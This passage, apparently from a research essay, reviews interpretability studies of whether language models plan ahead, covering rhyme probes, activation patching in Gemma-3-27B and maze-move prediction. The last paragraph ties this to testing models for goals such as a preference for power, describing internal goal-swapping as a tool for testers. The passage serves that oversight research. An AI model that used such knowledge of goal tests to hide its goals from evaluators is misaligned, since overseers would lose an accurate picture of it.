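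At the end of the first line, probes could detect the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family. But patching at that point had almost no effect except in Gemma-3-27B, where it shifted the output to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. The other models held the information there but did not use it, and continued to rely on the last word of the first line. A plan that probes can detect inside a network therefore may not be the one that determines its output.

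Arghal and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their mazes. From the model's internal activity, they could predict its next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. They could predict its first five moves only about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by guessing. When they tried patching, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. The information seems to be spread across the network, or at least they have not yet found a smaller part that controls the model's choices.

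The choice of method may explain some failures to find a planner. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an independent replication, in open models, of a planning circuit first found in a proprietary model. Methods that worked for studying factual recall failed for planning in the same model, so one method's failure to find a planner is weak evidence that the model has none.

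The result for Gemma-3-27B resembles a relabelling test inside the network. The researchers changed the intended rhyme without changing the prompt, and the output often changed to match. If this worked for goals in general, testers could swap goals without the odd requests that make swaps through the prompt unreliable. But a rhyme is a very small goal, and replacing it doesn't show that the same part of the network could plan how to post a letter. For now, a tester has to judge the trained network together with its instructions and tools, and a preference for power could come from any of them.
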